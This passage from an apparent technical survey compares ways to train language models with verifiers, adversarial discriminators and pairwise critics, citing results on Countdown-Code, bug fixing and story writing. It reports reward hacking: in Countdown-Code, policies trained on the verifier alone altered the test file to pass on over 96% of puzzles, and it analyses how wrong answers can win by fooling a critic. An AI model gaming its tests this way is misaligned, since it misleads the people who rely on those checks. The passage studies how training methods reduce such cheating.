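Cai and colleagues ran supervised training on 8 H100 GPUs for every model size, but reinforcement learning used 16 GPUs for their smaller models and 32 for the 7-billion-parameter one. Their critic shares its weights with the policy, so it added only 15% to the time per step on Countdown and 32% on harder mathematics. A separate judge can need much more compute. The best judge in Bou and colleagues' Countdown-Code experiment had about 19 times as many parameters as the policy.

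### Three tasks with a verifier and a discriminator

Damani and colleagues tested the multiplied reward on three tasks. An answer earns D if it passes the verifier and 0 if it fails. They compared this reward with supervised copying, the verifier alone and the discriminator alone.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to repair Python programs from coding competitions. The training set had 22,000 buggy programs, each with unit tests and a human fix. They measured accuracy and edit size, which is the number of tokens inserted or deleted. With the combined reward, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits were about as small as human ones. The verifier alone produced similar accuracy, but the policy learned to rewrite programs from scratch, even though it was prompted not to.

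In the story-writing experiment, an 8-billion-parameter policy was trained on 25,000 Reddit writing prompts paired with well-liked human stories. The "verifier" was a language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, that chose between the policy's story and the human one. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, judged the final test with a different prompt, so that the policy could not score well just by learning what the training judge preferred. Combining the verifier with the adversarial reward raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points on the second figure (200 test stories). Training with the verifier alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. About 30% were also overwritten, which almost never happened with the other methods.

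In Countdown-Code, a 3-billion-parameter policy had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could also pass by altering the test file. Damani and colleagues used the original test to measure true accuracy, which rose from 20% to 60% with the combined reward, nearly as high as for a policy trained on the original test. The policy cheated on only about 1% of puzzles. Without the discriminator, cheating exceeded 96% in all three runs, with KL coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01.

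A rough calculation shows why the KL penalty did so little. Suppose the supervised model cheats on 10% of puzzles, as its demonstrations do. A policy that always cheats, but is otherwise unchanged, has a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3, from that model, so a coefficient of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.023. Always cheating raises the pass rate from perhaps 30% to 100%, a gain of 0.7. The coefficient would have to be about 0.3 to cancel that gain, and a penalty that strong would also hold back useful changes.

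The 1% cheating rate is lower than the theory predicts. Since 10% of the demonstrations cheat, an ideal discriminator would score cheating above honest solutions whenever cheating made up less than 10% of the policy's passing answers. The real discriminator apparently had not learned to do this by the end of a short run. Cheating might return with longer training, so removing the cheating demonstrations is safer than relying on the discriminator.

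### Multiplying or adding the two rewards

Damani and colleagues also tried adding D to the verifier's result. This worked about as well as multiplying on bug fixing, but it was clearly worse on Countdown-Code because an answer that altered the test could still earn a substantial reward. The table shows why, using illustrative values of D.

| Answer | Verifier | D | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
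| Honest and correct | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Altered test | 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.02 |

Under the sum, a policy that solves 20% of the puzzles earns an average of 0.62 for honest attempts, which is less than it would earn by cheating. Honest attempts earn more only once the policy solves more than about 56% of the puzzles, and a policy that has switched to cheating gets little practice at solving them. Under the product, the same policy earns an average of 0.10 for honest attempts and 0.02 for cheating, and the threshold for honest attempts to earn more falls to 4% of the puzzles.

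Bug fixing had no such conflict between the rewards. The policy had no easy way to pass the unit tests without fixing the program, and D rose smoothly as edits became smaller, so adding and multiplying the rewards both favoured small, correct fixes. Unlike multiplying, adding also requires a weight for each reward.

When the policy rarely passes, multiplying leaves many groups with no differences in reward. If a story has a 2% chance of beating the human one, a group of eight has an 85% chance (0.98^8) of containing no winner, and every story in such a group gets zero reward, whatever its D. At a 22% win rate, this happens in only 14% of groups. These figures are only a guide, because the training judge may have been more lenient than GPT-5.5. Adding a small multiple of D would keep some differences in reward within groups that have no winner, but it would also reward well-written failures.

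Multiplying the discriminator's reward by the verifier's score also makes most sense when a score of zero really means failure. In Wu and colleagues' music system, the harmony rewards measure degrees of fit, and the system adds the discriminator's reward to them.

### When the discriminator can work alone

Without a verifier, policies learned style but hardly any correctness from Damani and colleagues' discriminator, while Bou and colleagues' judges matched or beat verifiers. Both groups used Countdown-Code, but their experiments differed in several ways.

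| | Damani and colleagues | Bou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 3B, Qwen2.5 | 1.7B, Qwen3 |
| Discriminator | Same size as the policy | Up to 32B |
| How it gives a score | A new classification layer | The probability of answering "A" |
| What it reads | Both program files | The expression, and whether the test file changed |
| Length of training | About 120 steps | Up to 4,000 steps |

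Training length has received less attention than discriminator size, but it could matter as much. Damani and colleagues trained for about 120 steps, making one pass through 15,000 puzzles at 128 per step. Bou and colleagues' multiplication judges needed 2,000 steps to come close to the verifier and 3,000 to match it. Damani and colleagues may therefore have stopped before their discriminator had learned much about correctness. Running their system for several thousand steps would test this.

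How the discriminator gives its score may also matter. A new classification layer has to learn from the demonstrations which features to use. Bou and colleagues' judge answers in words the language model has already learned, so it can use the model's existing arithmetic ability from the start.

In Bou and colleagues' experiment, training with a discriminator worked much better than supervised copying even when the discriminator was the same size as the policy, so size cannot be the whole explanation. But they tested short answers, and judging a bug fix requires working out what a whole program does. Their results therefore don't show that a discriminator could replace unit tests for bug fixes.

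If a verifier exists, using it alongside the discriminator is usually safer, though it doesn't always improve on the verifier alone. Multiplying the two made almost no difference on Bou and colleagues' arithmetic tasks, where style hardly mattered, but it helped on chemistry.

### A critic that compares answers in pairs

Cai and colleagues' method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), trains a critic to pick the expert's answer out of a pair. The critic's choice determines the rewards for both the critic and the policy.

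| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

The critic's best strategy is to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. When the two answers are equally good, the policy then gets a steady reward of 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1.

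On problems with a single right answer, the tie option can reward wrong answers more than right ones. If the policy's answer matches the expert's, the critic should declare a tie, and the policy gets a reward of 0.6. A wrong answer that fools the critic gets a reward of 1. Wrong answers therefore get a higher average reward if they fool the critic more than 60% of the time, so the method depends on a critic that can work through the problem.

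Several other measures keep training stable:

- Each update of the shared model combines samples from both roles.
- Half of the critic's comparisons use replayed answers from the policy.
- The update leaves out answers that run over a length limit.
- Separate weights on the two losses control how fast each role learns. On mathematics, the critic's loss had eight times the weight of the policy's.

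Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time on DeepMath, a collection of general mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| No written reasoning by the critic | 35.9% |
| No replay of older answers | 35.4% |

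Supervised copying reached 35.7%, so removing either the replay or the critic's reasoning erased the method's advantage over it. Without replay, the critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually rated every comparison a tie. Cai and colleagues conclude that every component is essential, but the evidence is weaker for some. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the gain from sharing one model could be chance.

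A gap to verifier training remained at every model size.

| Model size | Supervised copying | Reward from expert answer's probability | RARO | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| 3B | 39.0% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| 7B | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

The second column of results comes from a simpler method that needs neither a verifier nor a discriminator. The policy writes its reasoning, and the reward depends on the probability the policy then assigns to the expert's answer. This was the best of the simpler methods on DeepMath, but it barely outperformed the untrained model on Countdown or poetry.

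The ties may explain part of RARO's gap. After about 150 steps, the critic declared a tie in around 70% of comparisons, but the final policy solved 41% of the test problems. If the training problems were about as hard, the critic must have declared ties on many wrong answers, which then received the same reward as correct ones. It is therefore worth using a small set of checked answers to measure how often the critic declares a tie when the policy is wrong.

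On Countdown, RARO also needed more training steps than training with a verifier did, because its critic first had to learn what to reward. On poetry, the training rewards and validation score both oscillated, though the score rose overall. Cai and colleagues chose checkpoints by validation score, so RARO still needed an outside measure of quality even though it trained without a verifier.

### A fixed discriminator as a side term

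In *AAPA*, Qian, An and colleagues (2025) gave the discriminator a much smaller role. They trained policies to follow instructions that a program can check, and kept the program's result as the main reward. Before training, a 235-billion-parameter model wrote a reference answer for each prompt. During training, a fixed scoring model compared the policy's answer with the reference sentence by sentence and returned a similarity score between −1 and 1. The scoring model isn't retrained on the policy's answers, so it avoids the cycles and shifting rewards of adversarial training.

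The similarity score is a separate term in the policy's objective. Qian and colleagues recommend giving it a small coefficient, between 0.0001 and 0.01. The table shows average scores on two instruction-following tests.

| Training | 0.6B policy | 4B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 74.09 | 86.90 |
| Verifier with the side term | 79.58 | 88.17 |
| Supervised copying, then verifier | 77.40 | 89.75 |
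| The same two stages, both with the side term | 79.86 | 90.65 |

Their headline gains of 5.77 and 3.75 points are the differences between the last row and the first, so they also include the benefit of the supervised stage. Compared with the same two stages without the side term, the gains are 2.46 and 0.90 points.

Qian and colleagues also tried adding the scoring model's raw output directly to the verifier's reward. This lowered the instruction-following score from 76.25 to 68.47, whereas using a separate policy-gradient term raised it from 76.25 to 78.94. They conclude that the similarity score should not modify the task reward. But the experiment changed the similarity score's weight as well as where it was added. A separate policy-gradient term pushes the policy in the same average direction as adding a small multiple of the similarity score to the reward before normalisation.

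The directly added score probably had far too much influence because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four answers all pass the verifier and have similarity scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. With the verifier alone, all their advantages are zero. With the similarity scores added, the advantages after division are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so the similarity score produces a full-sized update on a prompt the policy had already solved. A fairer test would add the score with a small weight and skip the division.

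A small coefficient also limits how much the policy can gain by exploiting the fixed scorer. Answer lengths stayed closer to the reference model's than they did with the verifier alone, with no sign of the runaway growth that Ye and colleagues saw with a frozen discriminator. Their student's only reward came from the discriminator, while this policy still had to pass the verifier.

### When supervised copying is enough

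Supervised copying is sometimes the best method, as it was on Bou and colleagues' chemistry task, but it can also do harm. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), training on reference proofs made the policy worse. The paper's explanation is that a finished proof shows what success looks like but not what to try after a failed attempt. A short supervised run still takes little enough compute to try first.

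Older work on text generation shows why this baseline should be tuned properly. *SeqGAN* (2017) applied adversarial training to text using a policy gradient. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Caccia and colleagues, 2018) questioned whether such systems improved on supervised training. A lower sampling temperature makes a language model's text more reliable but less varied, so comparing models at one temperature can mislead. The paper compared models across a range of temperatures and found that supervised models offered a better combination of quality and variety than adversarial ones.

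Those models were small and did not reason before answering, so the result may not apply to current systems. Varying the sampling temperature is still a useful control because it requires no retraining. Damani and colleagues report using a temperature of 0.8 throughout, and testing other values would show how much of the lost variety in the verifier-only stories came from that setting.

Self-play offers another way to avoid a separate discriminator. In each round, the model writes answers, and training makes the demonstrations more likely relative to those answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, show that this is a form of adversarial imitation. The implicit reward is proportional to

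log(probability under the new model / probability under the previous model)

This reward has no upper limit in the original method, and the paper proposes a bounded version. Cai and colleagues tested a closely related method for three rounds. On Countdown, it matched supervised copying after the first round, at about 40%, then fell to about 32%. More rounds do not guarantee improvement, so each one needs checking.

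For robot motion, a frozen reward such as NEAR's is another possible replacement when the discriminator's scores keep shifting.

### Getting more from a verifier

A task without perfect verification does not always need a discriminator. A verifier can often give partial credit, for example. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* rewarded programs according to how many of the required statements the checker could prove. On code generation, the policy reached 93.5%, compared with 71.0% for a pass-or-fail reward. When the policy only had to repair a program's annotations, the gap was much smaller, 76.7% compared with 75.2%. Partial credit preserves differences between answers when a whole group fails, but Shang and colleagues found that it can also leave a policy stuck on mediocre answers.

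A language model can serve as an imperfect verifier when no program can check the answers. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained policies on medical, legal and financial questions with graders of different costs. Two low-cost options cut grading costs by about 99%, and the policies trained with them scored, on average, 1 to 3 points below those trained with the best grader tested. A grader's agreement with a stronger model did not reliably predict which grader would train the best policy, so a short training run is a better test than an agreement score.

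Reference answers can also supply partial checks. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward for open-ended writing into two parts. One checks for key content from the reference, such as keywords, and the other uses a language model to check style. Training with this reward did better than supervised training on ten times as much data. The method suits tasks where good answers share specific content, but not a story prompt that allows hundreds of unrelated plots.

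When checking everything in an answer is possible but would take many checks, a critic can choose what to check. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names one likely mistake in an answer, and an outside tool checks whether it is real. The critic gets a reward if the mistake is real, and the policy gets one if it is not. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote eight-sentence biographies, this method reached a factual precision of 0.889 with 76,800 checks, compared with 0.867 and about 439,000 checks when every fact was checked. Unlike a discriminator, this critic needs no demonstrations, and the outside tool prevents it from being rewarded for false claims of mistakes.

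### A short decision procedure

1. **Train a supervised baseline.** Try several sampling temperatures and measure quality and variety. If the result is good enough, stop there.
2. **Look for a verifier.** Consider programs, partial checks and inexpensive language-model graders. Train on the best one alone and read a sample of the answers that pass.
3. **Add a discriminator if passing answers are still unsatisfactory.** If they cheat or have the wrong style, and the demonstrations do not share the fault, multiply the verifier's result by D.
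4. **Check how often whole groups fail.** If most groups contain no passing answer, try partial credit, easier prompts or a supervised warm start. If the main reward measures degrees of quality, add the discriminator's score with a small weight instead of multiplying.
5. **If there is no verifier, test the discriminator on correctness.** Have people label a few hundred right and wrong answers in the same style, and check after the warm-up whether the discriminator scores the right ones higher. If it does not, try a more capable model, or one that reasons before judging.
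6. **Set a budget and an outside test before the main run.** A discriminator working alone may need thousands of steps. If the policy does not beat the supervised baseline on the outside test within that budget, replace the adversarial reward.
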